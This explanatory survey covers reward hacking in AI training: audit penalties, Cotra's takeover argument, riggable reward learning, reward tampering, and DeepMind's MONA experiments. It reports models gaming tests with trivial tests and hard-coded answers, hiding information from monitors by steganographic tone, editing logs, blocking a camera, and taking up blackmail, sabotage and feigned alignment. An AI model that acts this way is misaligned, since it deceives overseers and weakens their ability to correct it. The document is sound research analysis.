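If the trainer audits a random quarter of the accepted answers, it counts each hack it finds four times. As in the deterrence inequality, a lower chance of detection requires a larger penalty. A hack that earns 1 point and loses 4 points a quarter of the time earns 0 on average, the same as a rejected answer. But rarer audits make updates noisier. If the trainer audited one answer in a hundred, each hack it found would count a hundred times, and a single hack could dominate an update.

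### A test with a language model

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a given table, producing a twelve-digit answer. The tests checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits but an incorrect beginning, so the model could pass by copying it. The researchers first showed the model a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and wrong answers, then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 answers.

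| Training | Accepted by the tests | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, every accepted answer audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The acceptance rates are almost identical in the last four rows, so a trainer who watched only the reward could not have told the worst outcome from the best. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 audits per run on average, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. The difference between auditing half and auditing a quarter is within the variation between the five runs of each kind.

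With every accepted answer audited, the version without step three ended at 98.4% correct, slightly above the full method's 97.2%, but it learned more slowly. After five rounds, 65.6% of its answers were correct, compared with 85.0% for the full method.

The test was favourable to audits because they made no mistakes, the model had already seen how to solve the task, and there was only one kind of hack to find. A quarter of the answers is also far more than human experts could review in a large training run. The result shows that reliably checking a sample of answers can reverse a strong tendency to hack, but not how small the sample can be when hacks vary and auditors make mistakes.

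### Whether the effects spread to other behaviour

The importance of deterring a hack depends partly on how learning to hack affects the rest of a model's behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and a prompt that hinted at ways to cheat. It then tested the model in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its operators from installing a system that would detect misbehaviour. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules in order to gain influence.

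Models that learned to hack became clearly more misaligned on these tests, meaning more willing to act against people's interests. Models that never learned to hack showed no such increase, and training on a version with the loopholes closed also reduced misalignment. Anthropic researchers had already reported this result in November 2025. According to Jose and Stastny, models in that study that learned to hack in coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their trainers' aims.

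Neither paper's main result shows what happens when a trainer penalises hacks, and Jose and Stastny trained no model with a penalty. The results are only indirect evidence about penalties. If a penalty stops a model from learning to hack, the model should be much like those that never learned. If the penalty fails, the model learns to hack and probably carries the same wider risk. It is harder to predict the effect on a model that tried many hacks and lost reward for most of them.

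The effect also depends on how the training presents the hack. When the prompt stated that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case, the models still learned to hack but ended up about as well aligned as models that never had. Another team tried such prompts on other models and found no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same attitude in advance, with about 56,000 invented documents that described hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke approvingly of hacking, but after it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. A model's stated view of cheating therefore did not reliably predict what it would learn from being rewarded for it.

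## Whether later correction teaches an agent to plan for it

When developers repeatedly find cheating after the fact and correct the rewards, only cheating that goes undiscovered keeps its reward. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) that this could lead a capable model to plan far beyond the end of its episode and eventually to seize control of its own rewards.

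### The argument

Cotra imagines a company that trains a single model, called Alex, to do scientific research on a computer. Alex learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people at work, and then goes through reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, with people judging much of what it does. Cotra assumes that the company builds the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training is enough to produce a model that could defeat humanity, and that the company takes only basic safety measures. If all three hold, Cotra thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not. Cotra deliberately simplified the scenario and expects real development to be slower and to involve more models.

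Five claims in the argument concern corrected rewards:

1. Developers change a reward when they learn more about what the model did.
2. Training then favours policies whose reward is high after the last correction.
3. A model that understands its own training may therefore aim at the final reward, which can depend on events long after the episode.
4. Penalties for the cheating that developers discover teach the model to avoid cheating that they could discover, and so to wait for safer opportunities.
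5. A model that could control the corrections could keep its reward high permanently, so at some point trying to do so pays better than cooperating.

Suppose the coding agent can fix a bug in three ways. The tests score the fix immediately, and a reviewer corrects the score a month later.

| Fix | Average score from the tests | Average score after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Quick fix with a fault the tests miss | 1.0 | 0.1 |
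| Careful fix | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Quick fix with the fault disguised | 1.0 | $1 - 2q$ |

The reviewer finds an undisguised fault nine times in ten and cuts the score to 0. If the agent disguises the fault, the reviewer finds it with probability $q$ and cuts the score to −1. The review also raises the scores of some careful fixes that the tests wrongly rejected. Without the review, training favours quick fixes. With it, a careful fix scores better on average than an undisguised quick one, but if $q$ is below 10%, the agent scores best by hiding the fault from the reviewer.

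### Whether developers correct rewards this way

Late correction may well become standard, because developers can give provisional rewards without waiting, and correcting them later helps the model learn the long-range planning that developers want. An episode could last an hour, with its final score depending on what happens over the following months.

Raj's method corrects scores in this way, but he did not test it in full training of a language model. Developers who discover an exploit can instead repair the grader and train on new episodes, as Cursor did with Composer's invalid commands.

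Repairing the grader and editing an old reward both make the exploit less likely. An edited reward, however, depends on what happened to a particular piece of work in the weeks after the agent finished it, including whether anyone noticed a fault. A repaired grader scores new work as soon as the agent completes it. It still rewards any cheating it misses, but it gives the agent no reason to influence events after the episode.

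Developers can also reward long-term results without any later correction. Bansal and colleagues did this by including an estimate of future lost orders in the profit score, so the reward covered a month beyond the episode.

### Whether training favours the corrected reward

Under the policy-gradient formula, an episode's total effect on the policy comes from its first score plus any corrections, so training should favour behaviour with a high corrected reward. In practice, a late correction can have much less effect than its size suggests, because the undeserved reward may already have entrenched the behaviour.

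The *Appendices* to the essay raise a similar problem. Suppose a model breaks into the software that records its scores and gives itself a high one. Before anyone finds out, training strengthens whatever led the model to do this, and a later penalty may not reverse the change.

Training therefore effectively uses a reward between the first score and the corrected one, and this reward is closer to the corrected one when corrections arrive quickly and the policy changes slowly. This weakens the argument somewhat, because the corrections that cover the longest stretch of the future also arrive latest and tend to have the least effect. A developer could compensate by making late penalties larger or by returning to an earlier copy of the model and retraining it with the corrected rewards.

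### What a model can learn from a correction it never sees

For a language model trained on separate episodes, a correction only changes the parameters, and the update contains no information about when the reward arrived. If the policy has not changed in the meantime, a reward of −2 that arrives a month late therefore has the same effect as one that arrives immediately. The model learns what it would have learned from a grader that knew immediately everything the reviewer found out later.

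Delaying the reward by a month changes what the model learns only because the reward then depends on that month's consequences. The model could respond by acquiring habits that tend to hold up, such as writing careful code, or by learning to predict what a reviewer will notice and acting on the prediction. Both would earn high rewards in most of training, but they would lead to different behaviour when the model had good reason to think that nobody would check.

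Cotra's case for prediction depends on that difference. If training contains even a few situations in which the model can tell that a deception will succeed, a policy that looks for them gets more reward than one that is always honest. If it contains none, both policies get the same reward, so reward alone gives no reason to expect the honest one.

The model could learn from other sources that corrections happen. Its training text describes reinforcement learning, and Cotra expects a model that can do machine-learning research to understand its own training at least as well as the engineers do. Højmark and colleagues found that invented documents about a grader changed how often o3 broke a promise, so beliefs about grading can affect behavior. But those documents varied what the grader rewarded, so the result does not show whether a model would act differently if it believed that graders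 revised their scores a month later.

An agent that keeps notes across tasks, or has its past scores in its context, could see corrections directly and learn how long they usually take, as an animal learns the timing of rewards on a fixed-interval schedule.

### Whether the agent has to value reward

The main objection is that rewards shape an agent without making it want reward. If reviewers keep lowering the scores of code that later breaks, training strengthens whatever produces code that lasts. The agent may end up valuing reliable code, or satisfied users, and have no interest in the score the trainer records. Cotra accepts that this could happen and compares it to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but left them wanting companionship, money and prestige.

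The reply is that the argument holds even if the agent doesn't want reward. An update based on a corrected score could make the model care slightly more about its final score, or about something that goes with a high final score, such as a good reputation a month from now. Either would shift its attention from immediate approval towards later outcomes. According to the *Appendices*, even a model with an unrelated long-term goal, such as discovering all the secrets of the universe, would have reason to seek a high final reward, because future models would then be more like it and more likely to pursue the same goal.

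This reply gives more reason to expect long-term concerns than hostile ones. If an agent learned to care about its users' satisfaction, late corrections might teach it to care about their satisfaction next year. That would be an improvement in most respects, although the agent might still want to prevent its developers from changing it.

Cotra argues that training can't single out a benevolent goal. To earn as much reward as its competitors, a model that wanted to help people would have to deceive its evaluators whenever deception earned more reward, so it would behave in training just like a model with quite different goals. A wish to help may be more likely to develop than an arbitrary goal because it earns reward early, before the model understands its situation, but the same might be true of curiosity or a drive to finish tasks quickly.

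The answer depends on which policy training tends to find when several earn similar rewards. The *Appendices* consider three reasons to expect an honest one. Honesty may be simpler than keeping up a lie. Early lessons may last, as they do for most people whose parents taught them not to steal. Neural networks also tend to generalise better than theory suggests. Cotra replies that honesty would earn less reward than deception because evaluators have blind spots. Unlike a child, a model would also have learned a great deal about reward from text before reinforcement learning began. And a model that generalises well may simply go on getting high reward in new situations, by whatever means work there.

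Experiments on reward hacking give some reason to doubt that reward alone determines whether an agent learns to plan for later correction. In one result that Jose and Stastny describe, models rewarded for the same hacks generalised differently depending on how the prompt presented hacking.

### Why punishment might favour patience

Suppose that an agent earns $h$ on average by cooperating. If it tries to take control of its rewards, it succeeds with probability $p$ and gets $M$, or fails and loses $P$. Trying pays when

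$$p > \frac{h + P}{M + P}$$

With $h = 0.8$ and $M = 1$, the agent needs more than a 90% chance of success if the penalty is 1, 98% if it is 10, and 99.8% if it is 100. A heavier penalty makes the agent wait for a better chance of success but doesn't remove its motive. Developers would see fewer attempts and might conclude that the penalty had fixed the problem.

The motive disappears only if cooperation earns as much reward as control ($h = M$). Cotra argues that developers cannot arrange this in ordinary training, because a model that always received the maximum reward would have nothing to gain by improving.

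*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a later essay, proposes a way around this for models that want a high score on each task and don't care what happens to the model they become. It describes Cotra's scenario as a ratchet, with each round of catching and punishing leaving a model that is harder to catch. Under its proposal, developers would compute an update with nearly full reward after every task in which they did not catch the model undermining them, but would not apply that update to the version in use. If this gave the model 99% of the reward it wanted, and the model were 90% sure that the developers would keep their promise to do it, the model would prefer a takeover only if the chance of success were above about 89%, even with no penalty for failing.

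The essay warns that satisfying the model's small wants could make it lazy. It could also backfire if the model had larger ambitions, because those would then drive its behavior. If late corrections teach a model to care about outcomes months away, the remedy may not work at all, because a want that developers could easily satisfy may become one that they could not.

The experiments by Wong and colleagues give some support to the milder claim that penalties can teach evasion. But the penalties arrived before the policy changed, so the experiments are evidence about punishment in general, not about late correction.

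The step to a takeover is much less certain. A model can't learn to seize control by trial and error, because failed attempts lose reward and a successful one would end ordinary training. It would have to generalise from smaller deceptions that went unpunished, or reason its way to the plan. Developers could stage false opportunities and penalise the model for taking them, which would make it less sure that any opportunity was real. The *Appendices* reply that a very capable model might find a security flaw that nobody at the company knew about, and could be confident it was not a trap.

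### When the agent can influence what counts as success

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), studied agents that learn what they should maximise while already trying to maximise it. Their main example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. Becoming a banker is easy and gives a reward of 10 if that is the child's goal, while becoming a doctor is harder and gives a reward of 1 if that is the goal.

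If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable. To define the term exactly, let $h$ be a complete record of what the agent did and observed, and let $\bar{R}_h$ be the average reward function that the process assigns after that record. The process is unriggable if

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,\bar{R}_h$$

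is the same for every policy $\pi$, starting from any point in the episode. In other words, nothing the agent does can push the goal in a chosen direction on average.

In an uninfluenceable process, the right goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. If both parents always agree and the child doesn't know what they will say, asking either one only reveals the answer. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. If each parent answers by a separate coin flip, the child can't improve the average answer by choosing whom to ask, but its choice can still change the answer it gets.

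A riggable process can lead an agent to take actions that are worse under every goal it might end up with. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because it gets 9 (10 minus 1) instead of the 1 it would get by asking the father.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid, with money one square to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each move had a penalty of 0.1. In one version both parents would have said "doctor", but until the agent asked one of them, its goal was an equal mixture of the two careers. The agent learned to go straight for the money without asking. The money was worth 4.9 under the mixed goal but −0.1 under the goal that either parent would have given it. An agent with a fixed goal that it could not influence took the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

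Armstrong and colleagues describe another example that is close to a late correction. If an agent's goal is to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the agent cannot influence that goal. If the goal is whatever someone will write there in an hour, the agent can write it itself. If the goal is what someone would have written had they never switched the agent on, the agent again cannot influence it. They conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

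Late corrections are not necessarily riggable in this sense. A reviewer who applies a fixed standard to new facts about the code is learning how well the agent did, and the agent can improve the result only by doing better work or hiding the facts. The process becomes riggable when the agent can change the standard, for example by persuading the reviewer that speed matters more than security. The theory also assumes that the agent knows how its goal will be settled and plans accordingly. Whether language models do this is disputed.

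### Incentives to tamper with reward

Hiding facts from a reviewer is part of a related problem, reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem with causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. They say that an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. An event can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward.

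In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. At each step it earns the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. One diamond earns 1, and adding a rock brings the reward down to 0. If the agent could edit the program that computes the reward so that rocks counted as diamonds, the same two objects would earn 2. Written as a formula, the observed reward at step $t$ is

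$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the grid and $\Theta_t$ is the version of the program in use at that step. An arrow runs from the agent's actions to later versions of the program and another from there to the reward, so changing the program can be an instrumental goal. So can preventing the user from correcting it.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish changing the reward program from changing the information it receives. A coding agent would do the first by editing the tests and the second by deleting an entry from the log that the reviewer will read. If the score becomes final when the episode ends, a score-seeking agent gains nothing by altering the log afterwards. If the score can be corrected later, the log can affect the reviewer's verdict and, through it, the final reward. Each further review adds another stage that the agent might gain by influencing.

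The diagrams can prove that an incentive is absent but not that it is present, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another. Everitt and colleagues model an agent that learns in the environment where its rewards are computed. They expect many of the results to carry over in some form to agents trained in one place and used in another, but leave the details to later work. The next section describes one way to remove the path, which is to stop rewarding actions for later outcomes.

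### An experiment on how far ahead the agent plans

To test whether late correction makes agents plan further ahead, researchers could train copies of one model on the same coding tasks under four rules:

- The score is final when the episode ends.
- A reviewer corrects the score one simulated day later.
- A reviewer corrects it one simulated month later.
- A grader scores the episode at once, but already has everything that the reviewer would know after a month.

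Comparing the last two rules separates the effect of delay from the effect of better information. If copies trained under these rules behave alike, the delay itself had no effect on what they learned, as the policy-gradient formula predicts. The researchers would have to reweight the late corrections to account for changes in the policy. Otherwise, the copies corrected a month late might behave differently only because their corrections were weaker. The researchers would also need several runs under each rule, since the same training recipe can lead to reward hacking in one run and honest work in another.

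The measurements should come from tasks unlike those in training. The researchers could offer each copy a choice between a higher score now and a benefit that arrives a day, a week or a month later, and record how long a wait it accepts. A copy that writes more careful code but makes no other sacrifices for the future has probably learned a habit rather than learned to plan. If copies trained with longer corrections also accept longer waits in new tasks, that would support the claim that corrections extend planning.

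A second measurement could test whether a copy plans around the corrections. The researchers would let it alter the log the reviewer reads, and tell it that the review will happen tomorrow, next month or never. If the model cheated more or less depending on the review date, that would show it takes reviews into account. Højmark and colleagues' method would make this test stronger, because invented documents could give the model beliefs about review dates without any hint in the task.

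The *Appendices* describe the kind of result that would change Cotra's mind. Researchers would show that a model has some ability, set up training that rewards using it, and correctly predict that the model would do something else. For example, they might reward a model for approaching red objects and predict that it would approach purple ones. Cotra wants to see this many times in different areas. It would count as one such case if researchers correctly predicted in advance that corrections that came a month late would teach careful habits and no interest in the reviewer.

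In 2022 Cotra doubted that experiments on existing models could reveal much, because those models lacked the creativity and the understanding of their own situation to respond strategically to their training. The *Appendices* compare such experiments to aliens studying mice to learn whether humans will conquer their planet. This objection is weaker now that a model's beliefs about its grader can change whether it keeps a promise.

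## Training each action without later rewards

An agent gains from altering a reviewer's log only if the resulting reward counts towards the step at which the agent altered it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a training method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), in which no action gets credit for a later reward. This makes the optimization myopic, or short-sighted. To compensate, an overseer (a person or another model) judges each action when the agent takes it and rewards it for how useful it looks for the rest of the task.

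| | Credit for the action at step $t$ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | $r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \cdots$ |
| MONA | $r_t + r^A_t$ |

The first row is the usual return. The second row credits the action with only its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, $r^A_t$. In both cases, training searches for the policy with the highest average credit at each step.

The trainer treats each step as its own episode, adds the approval to the step's reward and runs a standard policy-gradient algorithm. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor to 0, as Knox and Stone's TAMER does, but the aim here is to stop agents from learning plans that people don't understand.

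### Why nobody has to detect the hack

A multi-step reward hack is a plan that earns undeserved reward only by combining two or more steps. Suppose the coding agent changes the project's logging settings at step three so that a fault it leaves in the code won't appear in the log the final grader reads. The change earns no reward by itself, but it raises the final reward from 0.2 to 1.

Ordinary training credits step three with the extra 0.8 and makes the edit to the logging settings more likely. MONA rewards step three only with the overseer's rating of making that edit in the middle of a bug fix. An overseer that doesn't know what the edit is for might rate it 0.3 and rate reading the faulty file 0.6, so training makes the edit less likely. This works even if the overseer doesn't suspect a hack, as long as it prefers a sensible step to an odd one.

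Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using the kind of causal diagram that Everitt and colleagues used for reward tampering. In ordinary training, paths run from each action through the later states to all later rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control those states and rewards. Under MONA, the paths from an action lead only to its immediate result, its immediate reward and the approval.

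The agent can still influence the approval it receives, so it still gains by making a step look better than it is. MONA therefore does not prevent single-step hacks. For example, a chatbot that agrees with a user's mistaken opinion gets an undeserved rating for that one answer, with no later reward involved. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are easier to catch because a single step gives the agent less room to mislead, and designers can make the steps small enough to evaluate. They offer this as a practical argument, without proof.

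Multi-step hacks could still occur after the incentive for them is removed. *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post about the paper, describes two ways this could happen. Each step of a harmful plan might happen to be the step that looks best to the overseer. Or a model might have picked up goals of its own, reason about them while it works, and choose a step that commits its later steps to those goals. Training wouldn't specifically reward this, but it might still favour models that do it.

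### Writing tests, then code

The DeepMind team compared the two kinds of training on three tasks, using the same step-by-step rewards for both. The only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but was not asked to consider how much of the problem they covered. The code earned up to 1 point based on the share of these tests it passed, minus 0.002 points per character. The rating of the tests counted for a tenth as much. The task represents work such as research, where people may have to rely on the agent to help define success.

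After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model had learned to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. Later it repeated one test and returned a constant. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary models earned more reward, but the MONA models did better on high-quality tests that neither had seen. Farquhar and colleagues report these results as training curves, without final figures.

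Cheating increased the model's total reward because the length penalty is 0.6 for a 300-character program and 0.1 for a 50-character one. Writing tests easy enough for the short program therefore adds 0.5 to the reward at the second step, even if the long program would also pass all its tests. A rating of zero for the tests would have lost the model only 0.1. MONA leaves the extra 0.5 out of the reward for the step that wrote the tests.

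It is less clear why the MONA model wrote good tests. Trivial tests are valid and correct, so a rater who followed the instructions exactly would give them full marks. Filan (2025), a podcast host, raised this with David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, who replied that the model doesn't start out writing trivial tests and that nothing in MONA pushes it towards them. He also suspected that the rater slightly preferred thorough tests despite its instructions, but the team did not run an experiment to check.

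The policy-gradient formula supports the first part of this answer. If good and trivial tests earn the same reward, neither has an advantage, and training leaves the model's habits roughly unchanged. A model that wrote trivial tests from the beginning would therefore keep writing them unless the overseer marked them down.

Models also sometimes hacked the reward in a single step by writing code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The length penalty discouraged this, because ten special cases take many characters.

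The task was also somewhat artificial. Gemini already solved such problems well, so to leave room for improvement, Farquhar and colleagues told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They think this affected what the model explored.

### Hiding nationality in a summary

The second task tested whether a model would learn to hide its reasoning from a monitor, for example by encoding it in ordinary-looking text (steganography). Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only its summary. The monitor deducted up to 1 point if the summary mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality.

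The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Over five runs each, MONA models scored about 0.4, while ordinarily trained models scored almost perfectly. The monitor deducted no more than about 0.002 from either kind. The ordinary models had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary described the finances favourably. For an English applicant with identical details, it stressed how little money was left over.

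To confirm this, the researchers switched the nationality on each application and kept everything else the same, including which decision counted as correct. The ordinary models' reward fell sharply, while the MONA models' reward hardly changed.

The monitor mattered very little. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary model still hid nationality in the tone. They think Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality, so it never discovered that it could do so openly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that penalties from a monitor teach concealment, but it shows that reward for a later decision can teach a model to hide information in an earlier step.

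Approval contributed almost nothing to MONA's result. The summaries stayed neutral because nothing pushed them to change, and the model learned to make better decisions from them. This worked partly because the applications were short enough for the summary to repeat every relevant fact. Lindner told Filan that with a long application and a short summary, the overseer would probably also have to reward the model for including the facts needed for the decision.

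### Blocking the camera

The third task was a small grid game with longer episodes. The agent could push two boxes around a four-by-four board for up to 50 steps. It received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the episode when a box fell in. But the agent could block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole without ending the episode, and then push in the first.

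Approval came from a simulated expert that pushed in only one box. Each action's approval was the return the expert could expect if it took over after that action. Suppose the expert needs five steps to finish, for a return of 0.95, while blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes takes fifteen steps and returns 1.85. Ordinary training favours this hack because its return is higher. Under MONA, a step towards the camera leaves the expert six steps from finishing, so the total credit is 0.93, compared with 0.95 for a step towards the hole.

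Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated final figures from DeepMind's released results for neural-network agents. Ordinary agents hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. MONA agents never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

The DeepMind team also used MONA to train an agent that already hacked every time. The agent dropped the hack about as quickly as a new agent learned the intended behaviour. Here MONA could remove a learned hack as well as keep an agent from discovering it, because the expert's approval favoured going straight to the hole.

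In a simpler version without neural networks, the researchers varied how many steps of later reward counted towards an action, from 1 (MONA) to all 50 (ordinary training). This horizon cuts off all rewards beyond it, unlike a discount factor. As the horizon grew, hacking appeared first from starting positions where the hack took fewer steps, and eventually from all of them. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents with a one-step horizon often failed the task, but a longer horizon made up for the errors. Lindner recalled that horizons of roughly five to fifteen steps still produced the intended behaviour. An agent with no approval also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, though it hacked less than one with very noisy approval.

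A longer horizon doesn't always increase even the reward that the trainer measures. Suppose one path brings rewards of 1, −10 and 100 in turn, and another brings −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the first path, for a total of 91. One that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and picks the second, for a total of −91. One that looks three steps ahead picks the first path again. Farquhar and colleagues use a similar example to explain why they cannot prove that a shorter horizon rules out any given class of hacks.

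The team designed these tasks to bring out multi-step hacking, so the results provide little evidence of how often it arises in normal training. It did not arise at all in a fourth task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but always went back to bidding up to their limits, as MONA agents did.

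### Approval that depends on results

MONA works only if the overseer judges each step without seeing how it turns out. To see why, suppose that the approval for each action equals the highest return any policy could get from the next state. The immediate reward plus this approval is then the quantity that ordinary training maximises, so MONA produces an optimal policy for the original reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove this to show that MONA can in principle be as capable as ordinary training. But if the original reward is flawed, the highest return includes any reward available through hacking. In the camera game, blocking the camera would then get higher approval than going straight to the hole.

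In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer with a frozen copy of the model. The copy read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as the summary's approval. Rewards from the agent's own later actions didn't count, but the agent still learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the tone influenced the copy's decision and so earned reward within a single step.

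The paper ranks ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe. The table gives an example of what each could reward by mistake.

| Source of approval | What it could reward by mistake |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task alone | Steps that only seem to help the overseer's own plan |
| The overseer judges how useful the step is, assuming the agent will carry on | Steps that merely look useful |
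| A prediction market or research team forecasts the result | Steps that forecasters expect to pay off through a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | Steps that nudge the overseer into a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task for real | Any hack that ordinary training would reward |

An overseer informed by a prediction market can be worse than an ignorant one. Traders might notice that a summary hides the applicant's nationality and correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would do well. Filan pointed out that an overseer is safe if they foresee both the hack and its reward, or neither, but dangerous if they can predict the high score without foreseeing the hack that produces it. Lindner agreed, but thought that a person imagining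 the future would rarely be in that position.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a related objection in 2020. If an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, a reader may approve because they imagine the finished book and expect it to sell well, without realising that it will be propaganda. The reader would then be rewarding a long-term plan on the basis of a mistaken forecast, even though the AI was trained to optimise only one step ahead. Lindner accepted that the policy with the highest approval could behave this way, but thought training was much less likely to find it, because each small step towards it would have to look better than the honest alternative.

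Heath tried learning approval from the results of past episodes in the camera game. One simple classifier estimated the chance that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the chance that it would lead to the hack. Approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did what the designers intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

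Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. The agent's average return was −0.363, close to the −0.5 of an agent that wanders until time runs out. An agent this weak has little chance to hack its reward, as Heath acknowledges, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

A longer run would still leave the main question open, because the second classifier learned from episodes labelled as hacks, and MONA is meant for cases where nobody can supply such labels. An accurate classifier trained to predict the observed score instead would rate blocking the camera highly. Comparing the two classifiers over a million steps would show how much of the safety comes from the labels.

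### Plans the overseer would not recognise

MONA prevents an agent from learning good plans if the overseer cannot see the point of them. Suppose an expert's usual approach to a task is worth 0.6. A better plan takes two unusual steps and is worth 1, but if the expert takes over after the first step, the result is worth only 0.3. An overseer who judges by how the expert would continue rates the first step at 0.3, less than the 0.6 for the usual approach, so the agent never learns the plan. Low ratings keep the agent from learning hacks in the same way, and the method cannot separate a good plan from a harmful one if both look equally pointless at first.

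An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. If the approval for each action is the return an expert would get by taking over after it, the best MONA policy does at least as well as the expert in every situation. The policy selects from all possible next steps using the expert's judgement, and the expert may not have thought of the best one. Lindner compared this to supervising a student, where it is easier to recognise a good research proposal than to come up with one.

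The paper's example of what MONA would miss is Move 37, played by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake. Filan doubted it was a good example, because Lee took it seriously and commentators began to see its point once they had studied it. He thought some openings discovered by Go programs were better examples, since people understood them only after playing out about ten more moves. He suggested training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea, which would directly measure what MONA misses in a game where the reward has no flaws.

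*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) compared language models that learned from the final result of a task with models that learned only from the progress each step made, with a discount factor of 0. The first group's choices came closest to the optimal plan, while the second group's came closest to a rule that considers only what the next step will reveal. The second group resembles MONA with an overseer who never looks ahead. A third group received step rewards based on a change in potential and still planned almost optimally.

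Designers can reduce the loss by making each step longer. Lindner advised choosing the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not undo. But longer steps are harder to judge, and nobody knows how short a safe step would have to be for a highly capable agent.

### Human ratings and larger agents

Lindner told Filan that training a chatbot on human ratings is already close to MONA. People usually rate one response at a time, and training optimises that response without counting what happens later in the conversation. The difference is clearer with agents that work for a long time. A trainer using MONA might let an agent work for an hour and ask whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and grading the result.

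The comparison also suggests a weakness in MONA. People who rate chatbot answers sometimes prefer flattery to accuracy, so an agent trained on their approval of each hour's work would have reason to flatter them too. Lindner expected research on consistent biases in human ratings to help predict what MONA's overseers would get wrong.

In the discussion under their blog post, the researchers answered the objection that such an agent would learn to impress its judges without getting anything done. For a task like booking a restaurant, they expected the agent to click the wrong thing occasionally and be somewhat inefficient, but not useless, because the overseer can see the history and approve of going back. They also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This gives the overseer a little information about outcomes, which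 the researchers considered safe.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still find and fix most reward hacking. That reason has weakened. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, reports that modern agents often cheat and that their exploits now involve more steps. MONA was designed to prevent multi-step exploits, but hard-coded answers to tests, another common kind of cheating in the report, need only one step.

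Nobody appears to have published a test of MONA on larger language-model agents by late 2026, and the core of the original team has moved on to other work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a DeepMind paper, notes that most methods for limiting optimization had not been tested on frontier systems, and names MONA as the exception. But MONA had been tested only on the two-step tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

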